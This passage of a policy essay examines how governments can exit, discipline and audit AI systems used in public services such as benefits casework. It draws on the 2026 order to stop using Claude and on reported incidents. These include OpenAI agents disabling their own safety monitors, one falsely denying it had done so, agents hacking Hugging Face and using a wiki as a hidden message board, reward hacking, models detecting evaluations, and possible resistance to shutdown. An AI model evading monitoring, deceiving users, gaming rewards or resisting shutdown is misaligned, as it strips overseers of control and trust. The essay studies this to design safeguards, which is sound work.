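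Governments can also take back services that depend on skilled staff, because the staff often transfer with the work. England and Wales brought the supervision of offenders fully back into government in 2021, after private companies had handled much of it for several years. More than 7,000 of the companies' employees moved to the probation service, so it could recover much of the skill it had contracted out, at least among those who had stayed in the job.

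### Restarting a benefits office by hand

When an agency stops using an AI system, there are no employees for it to rehire. Suppose a benefits office receives 50,000 claims a year and a trained caseworker can decide 1,000, so the office used to employ 50 caseworkers. An AI system now decides 80% of the claims, and 10 caseworkers decide the rest. If the office has to switch the system off overnight and has no other model to use, those caseworkers can decide only 10,000 of the year's 50,000 claims.

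In this example, finding the money and hiring 40 recruits takes six months. Training takes another six. During training, the recruits decide no claims, and each experienced caseworker spends half the day teaching four of them. The recruits then work at half speed for six months. The last column shows the same office if it had kept 25 caseworkers and needed only 25 recruits.

| Months after the shutdown | Stage reached | Backlog if 10 caseworkers remained | Backlog if 25 remained |
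|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Recruits start | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| 12 | Recruits finish training | 42,500 | 26,600 |
| 18 | Recruits reach full speed | 52,500 | 32,800 |

After 18 months the office can decide as many claims as it receives, but it still has a backlog of more than a year's work. Ten additional caseworkers would need over five years to clear it.

The sudden shutdown causes most of the damage. If the office could run the AI system until the recruits were ready, it would have no backlog. Leaving would still take 18 months, and the office would have to pay for both the system and the recruits. If it could switch to another model after three months, the backlog would stop growing at 10,000. If a contractor's 40 caseworkers had been doing the work, the office could have offered them jobs.

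A real office could do better or worse than this. A good AI tutor might shorten the training, but the remaining caseworkers may be out of practice themselves, and the office may no longer have the manuals and software that people used before.

### The order to stop using Claude

In 2026 the US government tried to drop a major AI supplier quickly. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted terms that allowed any lawful use. On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology.

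Reports differ on how long agencies had to stop using Anthropic's technology. According to PBS, most had to stop immediately and the Pentagon had six months, but Washington Technology's *Agencies begin to shed Anthropic contracts following Trump’s directive* (2026) describes six months for the whole government. The General Services Administration (GSA) removed Anthropic from its main purchasing marketplace the same day. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) reports that the GSA also ended a deal that had made Claude available across the government.

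The departments of the Treasury, State, and Health and Human Services (HHS) said within days that they would comply. HHS told staff that ChatGPT and Gemini were still available, so they had immediate substitutes, but saving existing work was a bigger problem. Thousands of HHS employees had only a few hours to save their chats and coding projects, and some lost work, according to an agency leader quoted in a report from The Hill, excerpted by the blog Spiegelstuff (2026).

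The Pentagon had more to move off Claude. Claude was the first AI model on its classified networks, and before the order an official admitted that the military would struggle to replace it quickly because other companies lagged in specialized government uses (Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026)). On March 6 the department's chief information officer set a 180-day limit for removing Anthropic's products, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). That period ended in early September.

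On September 10 Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Pentagon's technology, said about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By October 5 the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, more than seven months after the president's order. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of a BBC report, attributes the delay to the number of systems that contained Claude.

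Meanwhile, Anthropic went to court and won a reprieve in civilian agencies. The rulings came in two separate cases.

- On March 26 Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the order, though she gave the government seven days to appeal before her ruling took effect (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026)). GSA restored Anthropic's products, and by early April federal workers were getting notices that they could log back in, according to Swift (2026), in *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction*. The ruling did not oblige any agency to buy or use Claude, as the law firm Taft pointed out in Taft's *Federal Court Enjoins Trump Administration’s Anthropic Ban for Government Contractors*.
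- On August 27 Lin made the block permanent. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).
- On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in the other case, which concerned a different law. The Pentagon could therefore keep removing Claude and bar its use in defense work, as Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports.

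### What the order tested

The order provides evidence on how hard it is to replace a vendor but almost none on how hard it would be to stop using AI, because HHS and the Pentagon both turned to other companies' models. The civilian uses that FedScoop listed were mostly analysis, coding and summaries, where an employee can change tools without changing who makes decisions. A benefits office that relied on Claude to decide claims would probably have had more trouble.

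Even when the government only replaces a vendor, most of the evidence on how well the switch worked comes from people with an interest in calling it a success. Michael said users of the Pentagon's Maven intelligence system liked the new ChatGPT models much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either. Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of Palantir, which supplies Maven, said the change had no operational impact (Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Neither cited test results.

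Still, Michael said the Maven work had moved months before the rest, and Sankar said that people who build applications on the platform can choose among several companies' models. This fits the idea that switching is easier when engineers have designed a system to accept more than one model. Michael called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake.

HHS, by contrast, now appears more dependent on Claude than its quick change in March suggested. It gave Claude to all its staff in December 2025, after Anthropic offered its services to agencies for $1 a year. In October 2026 it announced it would award Anthropic a temporary contract without competition, ahead of a larger competition for AI services. The department said it needed "continuity of the existing Claude deployment", according to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026).

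No rival can provide continuity of someone else's product, so that requirement rules out competitors from the start. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, told FedScoop that the notice looked like an admission of dependence and that the services it described were fairly general. HHS had told staff in March to use ChatGPT and Gemini instead, and the Food and Drug Administration, which is part of HHS, had begun moving its chatbot from Claude to Gemini. Switching was therefore possible, and HHS may have wanted to avoid doing it twice, once now and again after the competition.

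In under a year, several AI companies offered agencies very low prices, staff got used to the products, and the introductory deals ended. This resembles Williamson's transformation. But FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) describes new terms with a 40% discount on usage-based prices and no minimum purchase. These don't look like the terms of a supplier that can charge whatever it wants. An agency can pay less by gradually reducing its use, though its bill will grow if staff come to rely on the tool more.

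### What contracts require

OMB's current guidance on buying AI is *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (memorandum M-25-22, April 2025). It tells agencies to pay careful attention to where they buy AI, whether they can move their data, and whether systems will work together in the long term. According to a summary on JD Supra, the memorandum recommends that agencies ask bidders for terms on knowledge transfer, data and model portability, licensing and clear prices.

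These terms address technical migration and records. If HHS staff had been able to export their chats and code automatically, they might have lost little in March. "Model portability" is harder to provide. A vendor can hand over a small model it trained on an agency's old claims, but a company that sells access to a general-purpose model is unlikely to hand over the model. The agency can still insist on owning its instructions, test cases and logs, which it most needs to set up a replacement.

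GSA has since adopted its own clause for AI contracts, effective October 19, 2026, as a policy it can use before formal rulemaking. Under the clause, described in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the government may suspend its use of a language model at any time. A June draft had allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed a performance problem. Vendors must also report within seven days any significant change that makes their model notably less accurate, less safe or more biased.

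If the government ends a contract because the vendor is at fault, the clause also limits the vendor's liability for the cost of shutting the system down to 25% of the order's value. On a $2 million order that is $500,000, so the agency in the earlier example, with switching costs of $3 million, would still pay at least $2.5 million. An agency that leaves for another reason, such as a cheaper rival, would probably pay the whole cost.

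The right to suspend a model is valuable only if the agency can manage without the model. The benefits office in the example could have this right and still be unable to use it, because each month without the system would add more than 3,000 claims to its backlog.

### Registers and supplier concentration

Agencies also need to know whether their alternatives depend on the same supplier as they do. If a benefits office and its backup contractor both use one company's model, that company's failure stops both. Public registers of government AI could help officials find such cases. Canada released its first federal register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyzed all 409 systems in it, from 42 departments and agencies. The register has fields for each system's developer and vendor, so officials can count the systems listed under each company.

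A count like this could understate concentration, because two firms' products may be adapted from the same model or run on computers rented from the same company. It also gives a minor writing aid the same weight as a system that decides claims. A more useful register would name each product's underlying model and estimate how long the service could run without that model.

Das and colleagues found that the register describes what the systems do technically but obscures the human discretion and training needed to operate them. This gap matters even more for ending the use of AI, because an agency would need that information to return to human casework. About 86% of the systems are for internal use, which may make many of them easier to drop than systems the public deals with directly. But an internal tool that ranks every claim could still be hard to remove.

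### Exit drills and parallel work

An agency can practice switching AI vendors to find out how hard it would be. EU law already requires banks to keep tested exit plans for technology suppliers that support critical functions. A benefits office could run 1,000 closed claims through a second company's model every few months, compare the decisions, and have caseworkers examine the differences. This would cost little and would show whether the office has its own test cases, instructions and records, or the vendor holds some of them.

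The office could also switch the AI system off for a week. It receives about 960 claims in a week, and its 10 caseworkers can decide about 190, so the shortage of staff would be obvious by the end of the week. But such a short drill can make the office seem better prepared than it is, because staff can get through a week by working late and postponing hard claims. The office also wouldn't learn how long it takes to train recruits. It should therefore also test how well its caseworkers decide claims without the AI system, and keep an up-to-date estimate of hiring and training times.

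Keeping some human casework alongside the AI gives stronger protection. Warner and Hefetz found that many US cities split a service between their own crews and contractors, which lets a city compare the two and gives it people who can take over. A benefits office would gain the same advantages by reserving some claims for its staff to keep them in practice.

This protection is expensive. If a caseworker costs $100,000 a year, keeping 25 instead of 10 costs $1.5 million a year and reduces the backlog after a sudden shutdown by about 19,700 claims. With a 1% chance of such a shutdown each year, the office would pay about $7,600 for each claim it expects to keep out of the backlog. Few budget offices would pay that much for insurance alone. The case for the extra caseworkers is stronger if they also supervise the AI system.

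A second AI model costs much less than having people do the same work in parallel, and it protects against the most likely problems, such as a price rise, a bankruptcy or a dispute like Anthropic's. It doesn't help if a court rules that a person must make the decision, or if both models make the same mistake. Paying for parallel human work is therefore most worthwhile in functions where an agency might have to stop using AI altogether and where delay does lasting harm, such as home care for disabled people.

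## Rewards and penalties that work on firms but not on AI systems

An agency that can switch suppliers can get better work by threatening to leave. Governments also pay contractors by results, make them compete, sue them, publicize their failures and bar the worst of them from new contracts (debarment). They also rely on the professional norms of contractors' employees. Most of these methods assume that the other side wants something the government can give or withhold, such as money, future work or a good name. These things motivate a vendor but normally not an AI system, so a method that disciplines the vendor may have no effect on the system that makes the decisions.

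### Seven ways to discipline a contractor

| Method | Effect on the vendor | Effect on the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Encourages whatever the agency measures and pays for | None, unless the vendor spends the money on a better system |
| Termination | Costs it revenue, so the threat can deter it | Stops the system, but the threat doesn't deter it |
| Competition | Pushes it to improve or charge less | None on an existing model, though the agency can choose a better one |
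| Reputation | Can cost it customers if a failure becomes public | None |
| Liability | Makes it pay for harm, up to any limit in the contract | None, because the system owns nothing |
| Debarment | Shuts it out of new contracts | None, and another firm may sell the same model |
| Professional norms | Influence its staff | Depends on what the system learned in training |

In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) tested whether promising a model money improves its work. They gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, counting zeros in a grid and copying distorted text. Some instructions offered money for each correct answer, some asked the model to behave like a human participant, and some did neither. The differences in instructions had no detectable effect on accuracy.

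The choice of model mattered much more. The best models got 82.5% of the answers right, while some of the cheapest got about 60%. An agency's money can therefore improve the work only if the vendor spends it on a better model. The experiment was limited because the money was imaginary and the tasks gave a model nothing to gain from a wrong answer.

A government can stop bad work by firing a contractor or switching off an AI system. The fear of losing the contract also encourages a contractor to do good work beforehand, but the prospect of a shutdown doesn't normally make an AI system more careful. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2025) adds that a shutdown can be very expensive when a lot depends on the system, and that some AI agents might be able to resist one. For a benefits office with too few caseworkers, a shutdown would be expensive even if the system didn't resist.

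Reputation disciplines a vendor only if people hear about its failures. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI stayed quiet for weeks after its agents used a German wiki as a message board. The company acknowledged the incident after a Reuters report and said that the industry lacks clear standards for disclosing such behavior, according to CTech's *OpenAI admits its AI agents used a wiki as a springboard*. A government agency could set its own standard by requiring vendors to report incidents, including those at other customers. Vendors may care a great deal about bad publicity, but the system that caused the incident would behave the same way whether or not anyone wrote about it.

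Debarment can also leave a faulty model in use. If the government debars an integrator for setting up a claims system badly, another firm can win the next contract with the same underlying model. That is reasonable if the integrator was at fault, but if the fault was in the model, the agency gets the same fault from a new vendor.

Professional norms can restrain a contractor even when nobody is checking. A clinician who reviews refusals for one of Medicare's WISeR vendors is bound by a professional code and could lose their license, and may decline to sign a refusal that looks wrong. The software that recommends the refusal has no license, so any comparable restraint has to come from its training.

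### A wrong objective without a profit motive

In the quality-shading model, a firm lowers quality because it keeps the savings. An AI system keeps nothing, but it can still pursue the wrong objective. Suppose a benefits office trains a system on old claims and rewards it for correct decisions and for closing claims within ten days. Because getting a missing payslip from a claimant takes three weeks and a refusal takes seconds, the system may learn to refuse claims with missing payslips. Nobody makes money from these refusals, and the office would have the same problem if it had built the system itself.

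*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes an AI system that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing video game. OpenAI rewarded the system for points, expecting it to finish the race. The system instead learned to score well by circling around targets, and never finished.

A contractor reads the terms, expects a bonus and chooses to earn it. In AI training, by contrast, a "reward" is a number that an algorithm uses to adjust the system, making it more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Training has usually finished by the time an agency uses the system, and offering it a bonus then has no comparable effect.

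Kolt argues that payments and penalties address the wrong problem, because people often do harm through disloyalty, while AI agents often do it through incompetence. For example, a customer service system may give the wrong answer about a policy it hasn't encountered before. But the boat-racing system pursued its objective competently, and a wrong objective can become more harmful as a system gets better at pursuing it.

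A developer could try to make rewards and penalties work on an AI system by building it to care about its own resources. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who points out that this would create the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve. If a claims system received more computing power for each claim it closed, it would have a reason to close claims that should stay open. A system that valued its own freedom might resist a shutdown, which is one of the few remedies that still work on AI.

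### Filling the gaps in contracts and objectives

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a computer scientist and a legal scholar, compare an employment contract with an AI system's reward function, which is the rule that scores the system's actions. An ideal contract would set the right reward for every action in every situation. Nobody can write such a contract, and the two researchers argue that nobody can write a complete reward function either, for similar reasons.

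| Source of the gap | In a contract | In a reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Limited foresight | The parties overlook a situation | The designer overlooks a harmful side effect |
| Cost | More drafting isn't worth the lawyers' time | More cases aren't worth the engineers' time |
| Things that are hard to specify | A court couldn't verify them | No known method could train a system to follow them |
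| Plans to revise | The parties expect to renegotiate | The designer expects to adjust the rewards later |
| Strategy | One party hides information that would cost it money | An advanced system might hide information to avoid a change to its rewards |

Human workers and AI systems respond differently to situations that their contract or reward function doesn't cover. Suppose a company trains a robot to carry boxes across an empty room and rewards it for each box. If a vase is later in the way, the robot knocks it over, because the reward function doesn't mention vases. A human worker whose contract also mentions only boxes would walk around it. Law and custom add an unwritten term about breaking things, and the worker knows that ignoring it could mean having to pay for the damage, being fired or feeling guilty.

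A rule against breaking anything would not solve the problem, because the worker should probably sacrifice the vase if the boxes hold medical equipment for injured people and time is short. So Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that an AI system must be able to predict how the community would judge an action in its context, and weigh likely disapproval against the action. They doubt that penalties such as fines and exclusion can transfer to AI. They are more hopeful about guilt and shame, since a designer could build in a loss that has the same effect.

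Firms can fill many gaps in their contracts without special preparation. A road crew that finds a burst water pipe will probably call the water company, even if its contract with the city doesn't cover burst pipes. An AI system will do the equivalent only if its training prepared it to.

The economic literature also suggests that when an agent's unwritten decisions matter most, the best solution may be to sell the agent the whole business, so that the agent bears all the consequences. A comparable way to reward an AI system is to train it on results beyond the immediate task. A benefits office could train its system on whether a decision survived an appeal and whether the claimant had to apply again. That would discourage the quick refusals in the earlier example, but it would miss claimants who gave up without appealing or reapplying.

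This comparison dates from 2018, before today's language models, which have learned a great deal about human norms from text. Most could explain why a worker should avoid the vase, but it now matters more whether a system acts on that knowledge halfway through a long task.

### OpenAI's agents and their monitors

In October 2026 OpenAI reported that two of its AI agents had weakened systems designed to catch misbehavior. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), both agents considered whether to preserve the safeguards, but treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. One took an earlier instruction not to send messages as a reason to turn off security alerts. The other falsely denied to a user that it had removed a monitor.

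Both agents had reached a gap in their instructions. A human employee who hears "don't send any messages" will normally understand that this doesn't cover the fire alarm. The agents apparently had enough information to see the problem, since they considered it, but they resolved it badly. They stood to gain no money from doing so, and OpenAI had no obvious financial reason to want its own alerts off.

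OpenAI said publicly that its agents' behavior could be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no "satisfying explanation" yet. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company had not determined whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring. The remedy depends on the cause, because clearer instructions should help an overeager agent but might do little about one that tends to evade monitoring.

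Other incidents suggest that persistence is part of the problem. During internal tests in July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later found that its agents behaved worst when they had a lot of time to work on a task that might be impossible, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI called the behavior unintended and said the models lacked some of the safeguards it uses in public products.

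Government work includes many impossible tasks. For example, an official can't properly decide a claim if the only proof of income burned in a house fire. An AI system instructed to decide every claim in its queue may produce a decision anyway. Letting the system return a claim undecided, without lowering its score, would reduce the pressure to decide such claims.

These incidents show that a capable system can act against its operator's wishes without a profit motive. They are weak evidence of how often a claims system would do so, because they took place inside an AI company, mostly in coding and security tests, and OpenAI's account gives no rate for such behavior.

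### How far principal-agent theory applies

Principal-agent theory has also come up in a debate about catastrophic risks from AI. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, described how AI systems might gradually gain influence at people's expense. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse*, replied that this fear doesn't fit the large literature on agents who fail their principals. In that literature, agents use their private knowledge to get somewhat more than they otherwise would, but the losses are typically modest.

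*What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI* (Carlier and Davidson, 2020) concluded that the literature offers little evidence for or against worries about AI, because its models leave out the features that cause those worries. Almost all of the models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. In the accidents people fear most, the AI system does something its users hadn't thought of, so models that assume this can't happen are not evidence that it won't.

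They found other problems too.

- The agent is rarely more capable than the principal. After a long search and conversations with specialists, they found only two papers in which the principal was the less rational of the two.
- Results depend heavily on small details, so a finding about one kind of task may not apply to another.
- Most models assume that a court will enforce the contract. Stuart Armstrong, in *And the AI would have got away with it too if*, had argued that Hanson's conclusion depends on institutions being able to stop abuses, which people can't count on with powerful AI.
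- Agents in the models work because someone pays them.

Carlier and Davidson thought the lack of a wage was the least serious of these problems, because a formal model could replace money with something an AI system needs, such as computing power. But an agency could use this incentive only with a system that wants more computing power, and Kolt gives good reasons not to build such a system.

One reader of Carlier and Davidson's post objected that ordinary principals often don't know what their agents can do, so economists could extend their models to cover this. Carlier and Davidson replied that the economists they consulted expected to learn little from such models, since the conclusions follow almost directly from the assumptions. Another reader suggested that the "contract" with an AI system is its motivation, which people set directly, so the contract enforces itself. That would be a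 big advantage over a contract with a firm, but only if training reliably produced the intended motivation.

The problem of the unaware principal can arise even with systems that aren't superhuman. A benefits office may not realize that its model can infer a claimant's nationality from the format of a phone number, and so may never think to prohibit this, even in a very strict contract with the vendor.

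*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues for applying principal-agent theory to AI, citing evidence that agents built on language models can acquire goals of their own, such as self-preservation, and deceive people or other agents. The theory studies this combination of unequal knowledge and differing goals. The argument describes the problem convincingly but is less helpful for choosing a remedy. Someone who designs an incentive has to know what the agent wants, and OpenAI couldn't say what had led its own agents to weaken their monitors.

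Legal scholars have proposed changes to the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of these proposals, notes that they rely heavily on the common law used in countries such as Britain and the United States. A German or French government body would therefore need to check whether the proposals fit its own legal system.

### The contractor is still a firm

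One objection is that the government doesn't need to reward or penalize the AI system itself. Its contract is with a firm, which wants to be paid and can decide for itself how to control its software.

The objection is right about anything the vendor chooses. The vendor sets the price, decides which model to use and when to update it, and can pay compensation for failures. Pressure on the vendor can also lead it to change the system. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model, trained for long tasks, that failed during internal use in ways earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, improved the training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. A customer with a strong contract could demand the same steps.

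Penalties can also discourage negligence by firms. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws, including an alert on June 27. The prospect of damages or bad publicity gives a firm a reason to hire more people to read alerts.

The objection is weaker when the vendor neither chose the behavior nor could have foreseen it. If a government fines a prison company because a guard beat a prisoner, the company can dismiss the guard, and the other guards will notice. An AI vendor can't pass the penalty on to its system in this way. It has to find out what went wrong and then retrain, restrict or replace the system, and if it doesn't understand the cause, it may fix the wrong thing.

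Larger penalties don't fully solve this. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a claims system has a hidden fault that would cost claimants $2 million, and the vendor must pay for all of it. The expected cost is $200,000. If the best available test would catch the fault one time in four, the vendor should be willing to pay up to $50,000 for the test. Even with the test, an expected cost of $150,000 remains.

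Doubling the penalty would make the vendor willing to pay $100,000 for the same test, but wouldn't improve the test. A large enough penalty could completely stop the harm from quality shading, because the vendor knows what it is cutting and can stop.

Liability would still be useful in the example because claimants would get compensation, and the vendor might invest in better tests or decline the contract if the risk was too high. But the vendor would have to be liable even if it took reasonable care. Under a negligence rule, a vendor that ran the best available test might owe nothing, and the claimants or the agency would bear the loss.

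A vendor's commercial choices can also make unforeseen behavior more likely. OpenAI presumably trains models to persist because customers want them to finish long tasks, but persistence also gives a model more opportunities to do something unwanted. The vendor's profit motive can therefore shape what a system learns to pursue, even though the system earns nothing. An agency thus has reason to ask what a vendor trained its model to do, as well as how well the model performs.

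### Public service motivation and trained dispositions

Governments rely on more than pay and penalties to control their own employees. Many officials choose public work partly because they want to help people or serve the public, a desire researchers call public service motivation. This is one reason a fixed salary can work for a caseworker even though a fixed fee encourages a contractor to cut corners.

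Developers try to give their models something similar. They train the models, without paying them, to be helpful and honest and to refuse harmful requests. In a benefits office, an official's or a model's disposition matters most when the rules don't anticipate a case. Suppose the instructions say to close a claim if the claimant doesn't reply within 14 days, but the file contains a note that she is in the hospital. A conscientious official would keep the claim open or ask a supervisor. A well-trained model might do the same, even though its instructions don't mention hospitals.

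Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) caution in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* that it is unclear whether AI agents can reliably reproduce the motivations and loyalties that officials have historically brought to their work. An AI system also can't be punished in the way a person can. An official who stops caring about claimants may still behave well to keep a job or pension, but a model with a bad disposition has no such reason to hide or restrain it.

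Officials and AI models also differ in who can change their dispositions. An official's values come from family, education and years of experience, and a new minister can't rewrite them quickly. A vendor can alter a model's behavior with an update, perhaps to suit its commercial customers, and the agency may notice only later. But this flexibility helps when the disposition is bad, because an agency can't retrain a callous official as directly.

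Kolt raises the harder question of whether an AI agent should be loyal to its user, the company that built it or some broader set of values. In a benefits office, the user is an official with a backlog, the company wants to keep its contract, and the claimant has the most to lose. An official can at least look to the law and an oath of office to decide whom to serve. With a model, the developer has to decide which instructions come first when they conflict, and the agency should know what the developer decided.

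Public spirit doesn't always stop officials from doing harm. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, public servants kept an unlawful system going for years despite legal warnings. A model might have objected more consistently, or it might have calculated the debts even faster. Even a well-disposed model can't protect claimants from everything the vendor does. If the vendor sends fewer doubtful claims to human checkers to save money, the model may have no part in that decision.

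### Controls that don't depend on motives

Some controls work whatever an agent wants. Carlier and Davidson mention optimal delegation, a branch of economics that leaves out wages and studies how best to limit the actions available to an agent. A benefits office could let an AI system approve claims and request documents but give it no way to issue a refusal, so that it couldn't refuse anyone even if its training went badly. Carlier and Davidson warn that this research assumes the limits will hold, which an agency has to establish for itself.

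OpenAI's October report shows how limits can fail. An agent that can edit its own monitor's code can remove the monitor, so the agency should keep monitors and permissions where the system cannot access them. The Korea Times adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring off. A simple check that blocks unmonitored software would work whether the agent was overeager or evasive.

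The procedural checks that Caputo draws from administrative law don't depend on motives either. An office can check whether an AI system stayed within its powers and considered the evidence, though the system's true reasons are harder to establish.

An agency could also track how often a system refers claims to staff. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system whose goals match its users' loses little when a person overrules it, so its willingness to seek human input might indicate how well aligned it is. But a strategic system could refer easy claims and decide alone the ones where it expects staff to disagree. The agency would have to compare the claims the system referred with a sample of those it decided alone.

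## Copying, testing and running AI in-house

Because an AI system is software, an agency can run copies of it in a hundred offices and have it decide a file again with no memory of the first decision. The agency can inspect a contractor's work and question its staff, but it can't copy one of its caseworkers or erase her memory of a file. If the agency has the model's files, it can also run the system without a vendor. In these respects, AI could be easier to supervise than a firm.

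### One model in every office

Officials often treat similar people differently. Copies of one model with the same instructions and settings will usually treat them much more consistently, so a claimant is less likely to lose out because of who handled the file. When the agency finds a mistake in the instructions, it can correct it for every office the same day, whereas retraining the staff of 100 offices could take months.

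The drawback is that a mistake reaches every office too. Suppose 100 offices each decide 10,000 claims a year, and a systematic flaw, such as counting a one-off payment as regular income, makes an office wrongly refuse 200 of its claims a year. Each office has a 5% chance of such a flaw if the offices work independently, and a single model used by all of them has the same 5% chance.

| | 100 independent offices | One shared model |
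|---|---|---|
| Expected number of offices with the flaw | 5 | 5 |
| Expected wrong refusals a year | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that no office has it | 0.6% | 95% |
| Chance that more than 10 offices have it | About 1% | 5% |
| Chance that all 100 offices have it | Practically zero | 5% |

The expected harm is equal, and the shared model will most likely have no flaw. But only the shared model has a 5% chance of failing everywhere at once, which would cause 20,000 wrong refusals in a year.

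A shared model's mistakes are a bigger problem than they look if the system for correcting them has a fixed capacity. A tribunal that can rehear 2,000 claims a year could almost always keep up with the mistakes of independent offices, but it would need ten years to clear those of the shared model. The agency would also have no unaffected office to take over the work or compare results with. If one office refuses 40% of claims and its neighbor refuses 30%, somebody may ask why, but if a single model refuses 40% everywhere, that rate can look normal.

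On the other hand, 20,000 people with the same complaint are hard to ignore. Arkansas's home-care recipients could challenge the algorithm together, whereas a single nurse who assigned too few hours of care would probably never have been sued. Real offices are also far from independent, since they follow the same laws and manuals. Robodebt applied one unlawful method across Australia using only simple arithmetic. The table therefore overstates what an agency loses by moving to a shared model.

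An agency could split the offices between two models. If the models' flaws are independent, the chance that all 100 offices fail drops to 0.25%, but the chance that at least half of them fail rises to 9.75%. However, developers train their models on much of the same text, so two models will probably share some flaws. A cheaper precaution is to try each new version in five offices for a month. The trial would catch a flaw that shows up quickly but miss one that emerges only through appeals.

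### Changing one fact

Traditional bureaucracies reduced each case to a few fixed entries at the start and threw away the rest of the information (Dunleavy and Margetts 2023, *Data science, artificial intelligence and the third wave of digital era governance*). Cheap storage now lets agencies keep full text, images and recordings. They can analyze these again years later, with better methods and for questions nobody had thought of when the case was open.

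An agency that has the full file on a claim can submit it to an AI system twice, changing one fact the second time. If a refusal becomes an approval when only the format of the claimant's phone number changes, the agency has found a fault. It could hardly have proved the same fault in an official, who would remember the file. The agency also doesn't have to trust the system's own explanation of the refusal.

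The method needs a baseline, because many models give slightly different answers to the same input. Say an office reruns 1,000 claims unchanged and 20 decisions change. It then reruns them with the phone numbers in a different format and 60 change. Only about 40 of those 60 changes are likely to be due to the format. Some edits also create contradictions in a file. If the office changes a claimant's age from 30 to 70 but her file still mentions maternity leave, the decision may change because of the contradiction rather than the age.

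To rerun a decision, the agency also needs the version of the model that made it. If the vendor has retired that version, the agency can test only its replacement.

### What 300 correct decisions prove

An agency can also check a random sample of decisions. If 1% of all decisions are wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 300 random cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An auditor who checks 300 cases and finds no errors can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. For other error-free samples, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives the approximate limit.

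| Cases checked, all correct | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) | Errors this allows in a million cases |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

An audit of 300 cases that finds no errors is compatible with about 10,000 wrong decisions in a million. To rule out more than about 100, the agency would have to check 30,000 cases and find no errors. At half an hour per case, this would take about nine people a year.

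The sample doesn't need to grow with the caseload, because 300 cases give about as precise an estimate for a million decisions as for 50,000. Caputo similarly argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that overseers can often reuse one evaluation of a system across many decisions, so the cost of oversight can grow more slowly than the number of decisions. Copying helps because one sample can cover every copy of a system, whereas an auditor who wanted the same assurance about each of 100 independent offices would have to check 300 cases in every one, or 30,000 in total.

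Such a sample can miss errors that affect a small group. Suppose a system wrongly refuses every foster parent, and foster parents make 1% of the claims. A random sample of 300 claims has a 5% chance of including none of theirs, and if it includes one or two, the auditor may treat the errors as isolated. The agency can draw a separate sample of foster parents' claims, but only if somebody suspects a problem.

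Auditors also need a correct answer to compare each decision with. They can check a birth date against a birth certificate, but two experienced caseworkers may disagree about whether someone is too ill to work. If reviewers overlook one error in three, an audit that finds no errors in 300 cases puts the upper limit on the error rate at about 1.5% instead of 1%, which allows up to 15,000 errors in a million cases. Reviewers could overlook more if they lose practice because AI decides most claims.

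### When a model recognizes a test

Tests before launch can also mislead because a system may behave differently in a test than in real use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), finds that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

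Logs may become less informative too. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, describes a test in which models solved mathematics problems without writing down their working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, up from six minutes for earlier models. If a model can do that much reasoning without writing it down, an agency's log may leave out whatever determined the decision.

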